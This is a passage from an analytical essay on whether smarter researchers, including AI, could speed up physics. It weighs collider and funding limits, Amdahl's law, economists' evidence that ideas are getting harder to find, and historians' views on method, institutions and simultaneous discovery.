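where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.00094 TeV. When two beams meet head-on, all their energy is available. The LHC's two 6.8 TeV beams give 13.6 TeV. To match this with a stationary target, one beam would need about 98,000 TeV. With the LHC's magnets, the ring would be 390,000 kilometres around, nearly ten times the Earth's circumference. Better magnets could not have closed a gap of that size, and the idea of colliding two beams did.

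The Texas supercollider shows that the limit can also be political. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that construction had begun when the US Congress cancelled the machine in 1993. She thinks that, had it been finished, American physicists would probably have found the Higgs boson years before CERN did. Some European governments had similar doubts about the LHC, and CERN shed about 800 permanent staff to help pay for it. In her view, the two projects differed in the willingness to see them through, not in the physics. If she is right, physicists knew in 1993 how to build a machine with about three times the LHC's energy, but more than thirty years later they still do not have one.

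The Future Circular Collider, the proposed successor to the LHC, would have a 91-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. In May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, unanimously adopted a strategy that calls for the collider, but it has not approved construction. Its *Resolution on the 2026 update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) restates the aim of reaching a final decision "possibly in 2028". Most of the money still has to be found. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion and reports that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has doubted whether the project is affordable. Some physicists object for other reasons. Hossenfelder, for example, thinks the money would be better spent elsewhere.

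The collider could start in the late 2040s, when somebody who began a doctorate in 2026 would be approaching fifty. Its first stage would collide electrons with their antiparticles at up to about 0.37 TeV, below the LHC's energy, to measure the Higgs boson and other known particles precisely. Proton collisions at six or seven times the LHC's energy would follow, probably in the 2070s. In the meantime, CERN has shut down the LHC for a long upgrade that will produce many more collisions at about the same energy. The CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) describes completing that upgrade as the highest medium-term priority for European particle physics.

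A muon collider might reach high energies in a smaller ring. Muons are like electrons but 207 times heavier. A charged particle radiates energy when a magnet bends its path, and the loss falls with the fourth power of its mass, so a muon loses nearly two billion times less than an electron of the same energy on the same path. Because muons have no known parts, all their energy goes into the collision, whereas each quark or gluon in a proton carries only a fraction of the proton's energy. A ring of about ten kilometres with 10 TeV collisions could therefore rival a proton collider several times its size. But a muon at rest decays in about two millionths of a second, so engineers would have to collect the muons, squeeze them into a narrow beam and accelerate them before they decay.

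In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies recommended starting a research programme immediately, with the aim of hosting such a machine around the middle of the century. Nobody has yet shown that all the stages work together. Better engineers could save decades and billions of dollars here, but they would still have to build and test prototypes.

### Waiting for an instrument

Supporters of the apparatus view often point to correct predictions that physicists could not confirm for decades.

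| Prediction | Predicted | Detected | Wait | What experimenters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 years | A nuclear reactor as a source |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years | The LHC and its detectors |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years | Extremely sensitive laser detectors |

The neutrino is the clearest case of a discovery that had to wait for equipment, however hard physicists thought. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle to explain energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a neutrino could pass through the entire Earth with almost no chance of hitting anything, and they thought nobody would ever detect one. Their calculation was sound, but they did not foresee nuclear reactors, which release enormous numbers of neutrinos. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines later put a detector beside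 a reactor in South Carolina and recorded a few events an hour.

Both equipment and theory delayed the detection of gravitational waves. The LIGO detectors had to register mirror movements of about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, as Krauss notes, and nobody could have built them in 1916. But theorists also spent decades unsure whether the waves were real. Einstein argued in 1936 that they did not exist, then found an error in his reasoning, and theorists did not settle the question until the late 1950s. Theorists were slow with the Higgs boson too. In 1976, twelve years after the original papers, three of them published a detailed guide to finding it, and even they advised against large searches because nobody knew its mass.

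The table also leaves out predictions that experimenters confirmed quickly. Paul Dirac predicted the positron, the electron's antiparticle, in 1931. Carl Anderson found it in 1932, though he was not looking for it, using a cloud chamber, an instrument physicists had used for two decades.

### How much faster could thinking make research?

Waiting puts a limit on how much a more intelligent researcher could speed up a project. Suppose a project takes a time T, and a share s of it consists of work that thinking cannot shorten, such as digging a tunnel or collecting data. The remaining share, 1 − s, is thinking. If somebody does the thinking a times faster, the project takes

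T × (s + (1 − s)/a)

so the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

As a grows, the term (1 − s)/a shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl used in the 1960s to show why adding processors speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share.

If a fifth of the project cannot be shortened, s is 0.2 and the limit is 5.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of the whole project |
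|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.7 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 4.98 times faster |

Most of the benefit comes early, and going from 100 to 1,000 times faster hardly matters. One reader who responded to the sceptics' case with this law mistakenly gave the limit as 1/(1 − s). That formula would give 1.25 for s = 0.2, and it would mean that projects with the most waiting could be accelerated the most.

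For a real project, the limit depends heavily on what counts as unavoidable. CERN approved the LHC in December 1994 and announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, about 17.6 years later. The collider produced data for only the last 2.6 of those years. If only data collection is unavoidable, s is about 0.15 and the limit is nearly 7. If the ten or so years of construction are also unavoidable, s is about 0.7 and the limit is 1.4. Better engineers could presumably have shortened construction somewhat, so the true limit is between these two values.

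The value of s also depends on the plan. Suppose a ten-year project includes four experiments of six months each, so that s is 0.2 and the limit is 5. A better scientist might see that one experiment would settle the question. Only six months would then be unavoidable, and the limit would rise to 20. The law also doesn't restrict how many projects can run at once. Running projects in parallel hardly helps with particle colliders, because the world can afford only one or two, but it could help a great deal with laboratory bench experiments.

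### General relativity and cheap experiments

General relativity is the hardest case for the apparatus view. Einstein began from a fact known since Galileo, that heavy and light objects fall equally fast when nothing slows them. He also had one unexplained measurement. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Later astronomers put the difference at 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. In November 1915 Einstein's new theory gave the same number. He needed no new instrument to explain an observation that had been available for 56 years.

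In this case, by contrast, the data came before the explanation. The same was true of superconductivity, which Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 and Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained 46 years later. Neither delay was due only to the time needed for thinking. Einstein needed special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces, and the theory of superconductivity depended on quantum mechanics and on measurements from 1950. Still, both delays were about as long as the wait for the Higgs boson, and better apparatus would have done little to shorten the first.

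Some important experiments have also been cheap. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had checked whether the weak force treats left and right alike, as almost all physicists assumed. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested this with radioactive cobalt cooled almost to absolute zero and found within months that it does not. A second team confirmed the result in a few days with a cyclotron that Columbia University already owned. The equipment had been available for years, but nobody had asked the question. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov used adhesive tape to peel sheets of carbon one atom thick from graphite, work that won them a Nobel Prize.

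In the foundations of physics, the recent record of cheap experiments is less encouraging, and that of expensive ones is not much better. In 2018 an American team used a laboratory-scale experiment to look for a slight unevenness in the electron's charge, which many proposed theories predict. The team found none. This ruled out some theories whose particles would be too heavy for the LHC to produce, and the experiment cost a tiny fraction of what the LHC did. But it revealed no new physics, and the LHC has likewise found no particles outside the Standard Model.

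Dark matter shows why neither thought nor apparatus may be enough. Astronomers have had strong evidence for it since the 1970s, so theorists have had about as long to work on it as Einstein's generation had to explain Mercury's orbit. But the evidence, unlike Mercury's orbit, does not give them a precise number that could single out the right theory, and the candidates differ enormously in mass. A better theorist might shorten the list or suggest a cheaper way to test the candidates, but somebody would still have to detect the particle.

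## The economists' view that discoveries get harder to find

Economists who study growth usually measure how much research a given amount of progress takes before they try to explain it. They find that the research required has risen in nearly every field they can measure. If it has risen in physics too, that undermines the sceptics' argument, which assumes that the problems stayed about as hard as they were.

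### The equation

Economists care about ideas because people can use the same idea any number of times. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a car factory. A second factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can use the first one's designs for nothing. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for building this into a theory of growth, and the simplest version of his 1990 model is

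growth = research productivity × research effort

Romer treated research productivity as a constant, so twice as many researchers would make the economy grow twice as fast. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones pointed out that this had not happened. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and growth had not risen at all. Jones kept most of Romer's model but let research productivity fall as knowledge accumulates. In the notation that later papers use, with a term for duplicated work, the equation is

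(dA/dt)/A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the number of new ideas per year, so the left side is the growth rate of knowledge. S is research effort. θ covers everything else that makes researchers productive, including their ability, their tools and how they organise their work.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If it is 0.5, four times as many find only twice as much, because they get in each other's way or make the same discovery, as three groups did with the Higgs mechanism in 1964. This penalty applies to many minds working in parallel, but not to one mind working through steps in order. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would raise growth tenfold, while the original researchers working a hundred times faster would raise it a hundredfold.

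The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, Romer was right. If it is 2, every doubling of knowledge makes the next one percent of growth four times as hard to get. A positive β does not have to mean that researchers find fewer new ideas in absolute terms. Multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(1−β)

When β is between 0 and 1, old ideas still help people find new ones, but not enough to sustain the same percentage growth. A larger stock of knowledge reduces the number of new ideas a given research effort yields only when β is above 1.

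Growth is steady when the rise in S^λ exactly cancels the fall in A^(−β). If effort grows at a rate n and knowledge at a rate g, the first term rises at λn and the second falls at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

Suppose effort grows by 4 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 2. Knowledge then grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Researchers | Stock of knowledge | Research productivity | Growth of knowledge |
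|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 35 | 4,000 | 2 | 1/4 | 2% |
| 69 | 16,000 | 4 | 1/16 | 2% |
| 104 | 64,000 | 8 | 1/64 | 2% |

After a century there are 64 times as many researchers, and knowledge is growing no faster than before. The extra researchers were still useful, although the second and last columns alone don't show it. If the number of researchers had stayed at 1,000, the stock of knowledge would have reached only 2.3 instead of 8, and growth would have dropped below 0.4 percent.

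The equation also connects two rules that others derived in different ways. When λ is 1, knowledge grows roughly in proportion to the total effort ever spent, raised to the power 1/β, so a β of 2 gives the square-root law in Chollet's simulation. If a "discovery" is whatever raises knowledge by a fixed percentage, the number of discoveries follows Rescher's logarithmic law.

If every researcher in this example suddenly became a hundred times more productive, θ would rise a hundredfold. Growth would eventually return to 2 percent, because g does not depend on θ. But in the first ten years researchers would make as much progress as they would otherwise have made in 98 years, and in the end they would stay about 115 years ahead, which is hard to describe as "somewhat faster". This calculation assumes that the new ability speeds up every part of research. The time it takes to build a collider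 would cut the gain a great deal.

So sceptics of superintelligence can't easily use the economists' evidence to support their case. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, points out that if research productivity is what limits growth, the obvious remedy is more and better researchers. The article then questions whether research productivity is the limit.

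### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Charles Jones, Michael Webb and a colleague. For each case, they divided the growth rate of some measure of output by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. If the result falls over time, research productivity has fallen.

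The economists studied single products because total research effort in the economy could rise without any one product becoming harder to improve. This would happen if research spread over more and more products while the effort going into each stayed the same. Counting the researchers who work on one product rules out this explanation.

The economists' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35 percent a year. This growth continued for decades, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to spending data from dozens of semiconductor firms. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, a fall of about 7 percent a year.

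The choice of firms affects the size of this result. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, notes that including Intel makes the decline much steeper, and that the published figure lies around the middle of the alternatives. It suggests that some companies may simply have become worse at research. That is possible, but a company can also look worse because it is working on the hardest part of the problem.

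Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose by about 1.5 percent a year on average between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop and on which research is counted. In medicine, research productivity was measured by comparing the years of life that patients gained with the number of research publications. In the mid-1980s each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight extra years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. However, research productivity in cancer had risen substantially in the decade before 1985.

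For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more labour and more capital cannot account for. Since the 1930s research effort has risen about 23-fold while that growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year, a rate that halves it every fourteen years.

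The equation turns these figures into rough values of β, if λ is 1.

| Case | Rise in research effort | Growth of output | Approximate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18 times | Steady at 35% a year | 0.2 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 6 to 24 times | About 1.5% a year | 3 to 5 |
| US economy since the 1930s | 23 times | Fell by almost half | 3 |

Transistor density is the most famous case, and also the mildest. It rose about three million times in the period, so an 18-fold fall in research productivity means that each doubling made the next only about 15 percent harder. By contrast, each doubling of crop yields makes further growth at least eight times harder. A hundredfold increase in research effort would therefore raise transistor density much more than crop yields. Nobody has a comparable figure for physics.

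These values are also less certain than they look, because effort and knowledge have both grown fairly smoothly, so the data can determine only the ratio of λ to β. If half of all research is duplication, ideas get harder to find more slowly than the table implies. To separate the effect of duplication from that of ideas getting harder to find, economists would need cases in which effort stopped growing or jumped. Once effort levelled off, growth would decline if ideas were getting harder to find, but would hold steady if duplication were the only effect.

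### Little left to find, or too much to learn

The equation does not explain why β is positive. One possibility is that important discoveries are running out. In *The End of Science* (1996), the science journalist John Horgan argued that discoveries like evolution, relativity and quantum mechanics can happen only once, and that researchers would mostly fill in details from then on. His argument reminds Sobkowicz of Albert Michelson and Lord Kelvin, who expected physics to end just before its most revolutionary period. Sobkowicz accepts that some fields may be mature, but thinks biology, astronomy and mathematics clearly are not.

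The psychologist Dean Simonton, who spent his career studying genius, made a related argument in *Nature* in 2013. He doubted that anyone would again found a science or overturn an old one as Einstein did, because scientists are unlikely to have overlooked a phenomenon big enough to need its own discipline. But he also thought a first-rate scientist today might need more raw intelligence than a genius of the seventeenth century did, because there is much more to master.

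The Standard Model leaves much unexplained, so the claim that there is "little left to find" is, taken literally, wrong about the foundations of physics. Horgan's better point, which is close to Rescher's view, was that the remaining theories may be impossible to test by experiment. Greater intelligence would help little if that is the obstacle, but it would help a lot if existing evidence is enough to make the missing discoveries and they are only hard to think of.

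The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). He suggested that each generation of innovators may have more to learn than the last before they can add to their field. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but either way each of them can do less alone, so they have to work in teams. His example was the microprocessor, whose inventors needed one person to conceive the design and another who knew how to build it in silicon.

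American patent records fit this account. Over time, inventors got their first patent at a later age, changed fields less often and worked in larger teams. Inventors in fields with more knowledge to absorb also specialised more and did more of their work in teams. But age at first patent hardly differed between fields, which surprised Jones. His explanation is that people in fields with more to absorb specialise more instead of studying for longer.

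The pattern is stronger among the most eminent. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors made their great contributions about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. An aging population could explain part of this, but even allowing for it, they began producing major ideas about eight years later in life, and they did not make up the loss by being more productive after early middle age. Jones notes that the loss is especially serious if raw ability is greatest in youth.

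Physics is an exception, and it shows that a good enough new theory can reduce the burden of knowledge. Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied 525 Nobel winners in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011). The share of prize-winning physics done by people aged 30 or under rose to a peak of 31 percent in 1923, and the share done by those aged 40 or under peaked at 78 percent in 1934. By 2000 the share for those 40 or under had dropped to 19 percent, and the share for those 30 or under was close to zero. Heisenberg and Dirac were both 23 in 1925, when they began the work that made them famous. Quantum mechanics made much of the older physics unnecessary for them, so they had less to learn. Much of their work was also theory, which people tend to do younger than experiments.

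The burden of knowledge suggests that a fast learner would have a growing advantage. Suppose that students begin at 18, need 12 years to reach the edge of their field and do their best work before 40, which gives them ten good years. Someone who learns twice as fast reaches the edge at 24 and has sixteen. If the amount to learn then doubles, the ordinary student gets there at 42, too late, while the fast one gets there at 30 and still has ten years. A mind that could master several fields would also avoid some of the meetings, misunderstandings and missed connections of a team of specialists. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, mention this as one way AI could help, by making existing knowledge easier to navigate and letting small teams do work that used to take large ones.

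Age is indirect evidence, though. Physicists may start late because universities keep them in temporary posts for longer, and the shortage of professorships that Goodstein described would also delay them. Jones found that the late start closely follows the age at which people finish their doctorates, but universities can lengthen doctorates for reasons unrelated to how much there is to know.

### Should anyone have expected faster progress?

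Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, heard these findings at a conference and thought the other participants were wrong to be surprised by them. He argued that we should expect exponentially growing effort to produce constant progress unless there is evidence against it. He calculated that if economic growth had kept up with the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be 50 percent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million by 2018. Psychology began with perhaps ten people who had ten revolutionary insights between them, but nobody expects today's hundred thousand psychologists to have a hundred thousand such insights.

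Other people at the conference had asked why the percentage growth in transistors per chip should be compared with the absolute number of researchers, when both transistors and researchers have grown exponentially. Webb answered that a typical discovery has a percentage effect. If a new material makes transistors 5 percent smaller along one dimension, 5 percent more of them fit on the chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million. A constant number of researchers making such discoveries at a constant rate should therefore produce constant percentage growth.

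This is a good answer for transistors, because engineers do shrink them by percentages, but it is less obviously right elsewhere. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, asked why this should be the benchmark. The question matters a great deal for physics, because no one can say what it would mean to increase the laws of nature by 5 percent.

Alexander's examples establish that discovery does not simply scale with the number of people, but they are less helpful in explaining why. He considered three explanations: that only a few geniuses matter and the recruits are merely competent, that the academic system has got worse, and that the easy discoveries have gone. He favoured the third because the pattern seemed to extend back to ancient Greece, whose thinkers made many great discoveries with perhaps a thousandth of today's number of scientists. He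 also reasoned that more people should have meant more geniuses, and that the academic system cannot have been getting worse since ancient Greece.

But some of Alexander's evidence is weak. He also cites marathon times, which have improved no faster even though the number of marathons has soared, but the human body limits running speed, and knowledge may have no such limit. If a hundred thousand psychologists fail to have ten thousand times as many insights as ten did, the cause could as easily be duplicated work as greater difficulty. In the equation, a low λ and a high β are hard to tell apart from this kind of comparison. Alexander concedes that calling something the null hypothesis does not explain it.

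*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on a forum about progress, accepts that each advance takes more effort but says that people also get better at making advances. Over the long run the second effect has usually been larger, so growth has accelerated rather than staying constant, and the post treats the slowdown of the last fifty years as the exception. The equation can fit both periods even if β never changes, because growth speeds up when the number of researchers starts to rise faster and slows when that rise weakens.

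### Are ideas harder to find, or only growth?

A more serious challenge is that Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from economic growth or crop yields. Suppose breeders invented better seeds every year but farmers stopped buying them. Yields would stagnate, and research productivity would appear to fall even though the breeders were doing as well as ever.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026; working paper 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues examine the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth. They used confidential census records to match every American private business with employees to its patents from 1977 to 2021. They treat patents as a measure of ideas and test four things that "harder to find" could mean.

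American firms as a whole obtain more patents per research dollar than they used to, although the number has fallen among companies listed on the stock market, as earlier researchers had found. Increases in research spending also have a larger effect. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research obtained about 2.6 percent more patents, compared with 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. If ideas had been getting scarcer for everybody, the average firm should have obtained fewer patents for the same research, but only two of the 18 versions of this calculation show a statistically significant long-term decline. Nor have patents become less closely connected with growth. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's patents was associated with 1.2 points more growth in its sales per worker at the start of the period and 3.7 points more at the end.

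The part of firms' growth that is unrelated to their own patents has fallen. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. Asterisk's article attributes the fall to markets in which less productive companies keep customers who would once have moved to better ones.

Many modern patents might be trivial, so the paper counts "breakthrough" patents separately. These are patents, such as the telephone's, whose wording is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar have also risen, roughly threefold according to Asterisk. Manufacturers produced 73 percent of breakthroughs in the 1970s but only 12 percent by the 2010s, while information, management and professional services now account for 66 percent. New fields may have been replacing exhausted ones, in which case ideas could have become harder to find within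 each field but not in the economy as a whole. The measure is based on wording, so it may reflect new vocabulary as well as new technology.

The stock market's valuation of the average new patent has fallen. Asterisk interprets this as a sign that markets reward good ideas less than they used to, but the valuation would also fall if the ideas had become less valuable.

The two groups of economists also measure different things. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues divide percentage growth by research effort. When λ is 1 in the equation, the first measure is θ × A^(1−β) and the second is θ × A^(−β). If β is, say, 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples, the first doubles and the second halves. Research productivity would then have risen by one definition and fallen by the other, with no contradiction in the data.

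This reconciliation is only partial. Fort and colleagues also find that the stock of patents has grown at an increasing percentage rate. But research spending roughly tripled in their data, so the second measure would still have fallen unless the growth rate of patents also tripled. And a β below 1 is far from the value of about 3 that Bloom's group found for the whole economy. Either the economy-wide decline has causes besides the difficulty of research, as Fort's group maintains, or patents are a poor measure of the ideas that matter for growth. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others could be the ones getting scarcer.

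### From chips to physics

Patents cannot explain any stagnation in the foundations of physics, because nobody can patent a law of nature. The need to win customers cannot explain it either, because a new theory of dark matter would count as progress as soon as physicists had tested it. If the foundations have stagnated, the difficulty must lie in the research itself or in the conditions in which people do it.

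*Science is getting harder*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy on New Things Under the Sun, finds that across science as a whole, the number of papers has kept pace with the number of authors, as it nearly has in physics. But the range of topics may have stopped growing. One study took samples of 10,000 topics from paper titles and counted how many were different. The number rose through most of the twentieth century, levelled off at some point after the 1970s and has recently dipped. Papers could be returning to the same topics more often, or authors could have settled on more standard titles.

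Inventors also seem less interested in recent science. Around 2000, American patents that drew on academic research cited an average of about four papers from the previous five years. By 2015, the average was below 3.5. This evidence helps because inventors have little reason to flatter senior academics. But patent citations measure usefulness to technology, and an advance in fundamental physics can take decades to become useful, if it ever does.

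Castellacci and colleagues distinguish at least five measures of research productivity and note that they do not all follow the same trend. Papers per researcher have gone up, while measures of novelty and major breakthroughs have not. People on either side can therefore cite a measure that supports their view. In physics they have even more measures to choose from, because people disagree about whether to count newly confirmed phenomena or only new fundamental laws.

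If fundamental laws are the right thing to count, the economists' equation fits the history badly. It predicts a gradual decline. In the example with β at 2, growth would have fallen from 2 percent to about 0.7 percent over fifty years even if the number of researchers had stopped rising in 1973, and worldwide it kept rising. Physicists instead had two decades of success followed by something close to a halt. Fundamental laws are few, so part of the gap between the prediction and the history may be chance. But a halt looks more like the result of a barrier than of gradually increasing difficulty, and the barrier may be the energy that colliders can reach.

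The equation fits physics in the broad sense better, since a much larger workforce than in 1950 has produced important results at a fairly steady rate. Chip research is largely applied physics and engineering, and a large rise in effort kept it progressing for over forty years. Nintil doubted that the easy discoveries had run out in chips, but thought that this explanation fit the data for physics.

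Even with a perfect measure of output, Bloom and colleagues could not observe β directly. They observe that growth per researcher has fallen, and they attribute the fall to the growing stock of ideas by assuming that θ has stayed the same. As Fort and colleagues point out, research productivity could change for many other reasons, including government policy. If the average ability of researchers had declined, or if universities had become worse at letting people do research, θ would have fallen and the figures would look the same. One suggestion at Alexander's conference was that underpaid doctoral students, endless grant applications and bad funding decisions had made academic science 25 times less effective than in the 1930s. That effect seems implausibly large, but the growth statistics do not rule it out.

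## The historians' and sociologists' view that organisation and method matter most

Growth figures cannot separate researchers' ability from how they organise their work, but historical comparisons sometimes can. Isaac Newton's England had modern science and Aristotle's Athens did not, although their people had much the same brains, so inborn ability explains little of the difference. Many historians and sociologists suspect that it explains just as little about why physics did better in some decades than in others.

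### From Athens to Newton's England

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks the Greeks lacked a rule for arguing. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he points out that ancient thinkers had plenty of good hypotheses. By the fall of Rome somebody had proposed almost every possible arrangement of the earth, the planets and the sun, including the correct one, which Aristarchus suggested in the third century BCE. But nobody could show which was right, and general agreement took another thousand years.

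Strevens argues that modern scientists manage this because they follow an "iron rule" of settling disputes by empirical evidence alone. The rule applies only to public argument, so a scientist may privately believe a theory because it is beautiful or suits a religion. But winning the argument takes new observations, so scientists carry out tedious and expensive measurements that they would otherwise avoid. The small details they collect eventually leave one theory ahead of its rivals.

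In *Science's Strategic Irrationality*, a chapter of the same book, Strevens compares Aristotle with Newton. Aristotle observed carefully and put observation above philosophy when the two conflicted, but he was content to explain broad patterns, whereas Newton required his theory to reproduce the exact paths of the planets. Strevens thinks Aristotle would have rejected the iron rule because it would have deprived him of philosophical reasoning, a valuable source of knowledge, and given him nothing in return. If so, high intelligence did not help in finding the rule and may even have hindered it.

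Strevens does not think that instruments made the difference either, because Tycho Brahe's naked-eye observations of the planets would have been enough to support the new physics of gravity. But physicists have followed the iron rule since long before 1950, so it cannot by itself explain why their progress later slowed. It could help explain the slowdown only if evidence was also scarce, because the rule produces agreement only when scientists have new observations to argue with.

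Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, puts more weight on culture and institutions. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains his distinction between knowing why something works and knowing how to make it work. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly knew only how to make things work, so they found it hard to improve on what they had and wasted effort on perpetual motion machines and on trying to turn metals into gold. From the sixteenth century, scholars and craftsmen learned more from each other. Discoveries about air pressure helped engineers improve the steam engine, and Britain had enough skilled artisans to turn such designs into products.

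Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, attributes Europe's lead to "attitude and aptitude" and rejects the idea that Europeans were wiser than other people. After 1500 Europeans gradually stopped assuming that the ancients knew best. Scholars needed patrons and attracted them by building a reputation among other scholars, which meant publishing what they found. In 1666 the mathematician Vincenzo Viviani had offers from the kings of France and Poland, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany had to make a counter-offer to keep him. Europe was also politically divided, which made it hard for anyone to suppress a new idea everywhere. *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, a review in Engelsberg Ideas, finds this part of the theory less satisfactory. China invented gunpowder, printing and the compass, and it remains hard to say why the country had no industrial revolution.

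The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, go further than either, claiming that since the development of language the intelligence of individuals "has not been a bottleneck for the achievements of humanity". In their view, Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he had more earlier work to build on. They also draw an analogy with computers. Above a fairly low threshold of complexity, any kind of computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so the resources of the whole system matter rather than the complexity of each part.

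Barak and Edelman's conclusion does not follow. Suppose that progress equals ability multiplied by everything else. If ability stayed the same for two thousand years, everything else would account for all the progress in that time, as they describe. Yet doubling ability would still have doubled progress, and we could not observe that effect in a history where ability never changed. The analogy with computers has a similar weakness, because a slow computer that can run any program in principle may need a million years to finish. The comparison with Archimedes does show that a great mind achieves far less without predecessors.

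### Simultaneous discovery

If the state of knowledge matters more than the individual, different people should often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton collected evidence that they do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he said that historians had recorded thousands of cases, and cited a list of some 150 that two sociologists had compiled in 1922. He concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem, and said that people had been reaching the same conclusion independently for centuries.

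In an earlier article, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Merton suggested that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those with a single discoverer are the ones that need a special explanation. In many such cases, other researchers may have heard the news and stopped. In *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), the cosmologist Jim Peebles describes multiple discovery as a common experience. It happened to his own group in the mid-1960s, when they worked out that the Big Bang should have left faint radiation throughout space and began building a receiver to look for it, unaware that Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted the radiation in 1948.

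Merton's idea affects the argument about the number of physicists. If each discovery within reach has on average m independent discoverers in a given period, and chance decides the actual number, then that number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−m).

| Average number of discoverers (m) | Nobody finds it | One person does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
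| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

When m is 1, scientists make 63 percent of the discoveries within reach. Twice as many scientists would make 86 percent, and further scientists of the same ability would soon mostly duplicate one another's work. This could explain why physics did not speed up when the profession grew much larger. It is not evidence against the importance of intelligence, because an abler physicist might bring new discoveries within reach.

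Discoverers are spread less evenly across real discoveries than the table assumes. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 that Dean Simonton had gathered over a decade, and two modern collections. In all of them, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict. If that is because some discoveries are much easier to make than others, more discoveries must also go unmade than the table shows.

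Li and his colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. A collection of discoveries that several people made independently cannot establish this, because it leaves out those that only one person made and those that everyone missed. One of their examples is also doubtful. They say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix of DNA in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Franklin's data before they published their own proposal. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) has a similar limitation. Of 80 papers in a study of Nobel-winning work, 34 mention an independent discovery of the same thing, but the 80 were not a random sample.

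General relativity is the usual candidate for a discovery that depended on one person. David Hilbert reached nearly the same equations as Einstein in November 1915, but he had learned about the problem from Einstein's lectures that summer. Without Einstein, physicists might have waited decades for the theory.

Merton did not dismiss genius. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* quotes his remark that a genius is "merely an efficient source of insight". Merton found that Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that the other discoverers were some 30 people, several of them eminent. None of these discoveries depended on Kelvin, but it took about 30 other scientists to make them all without him. This is a strong argument that ability matters, even though multiple discoveries are usually cited as evidence that it does not.

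### American physics after 1945

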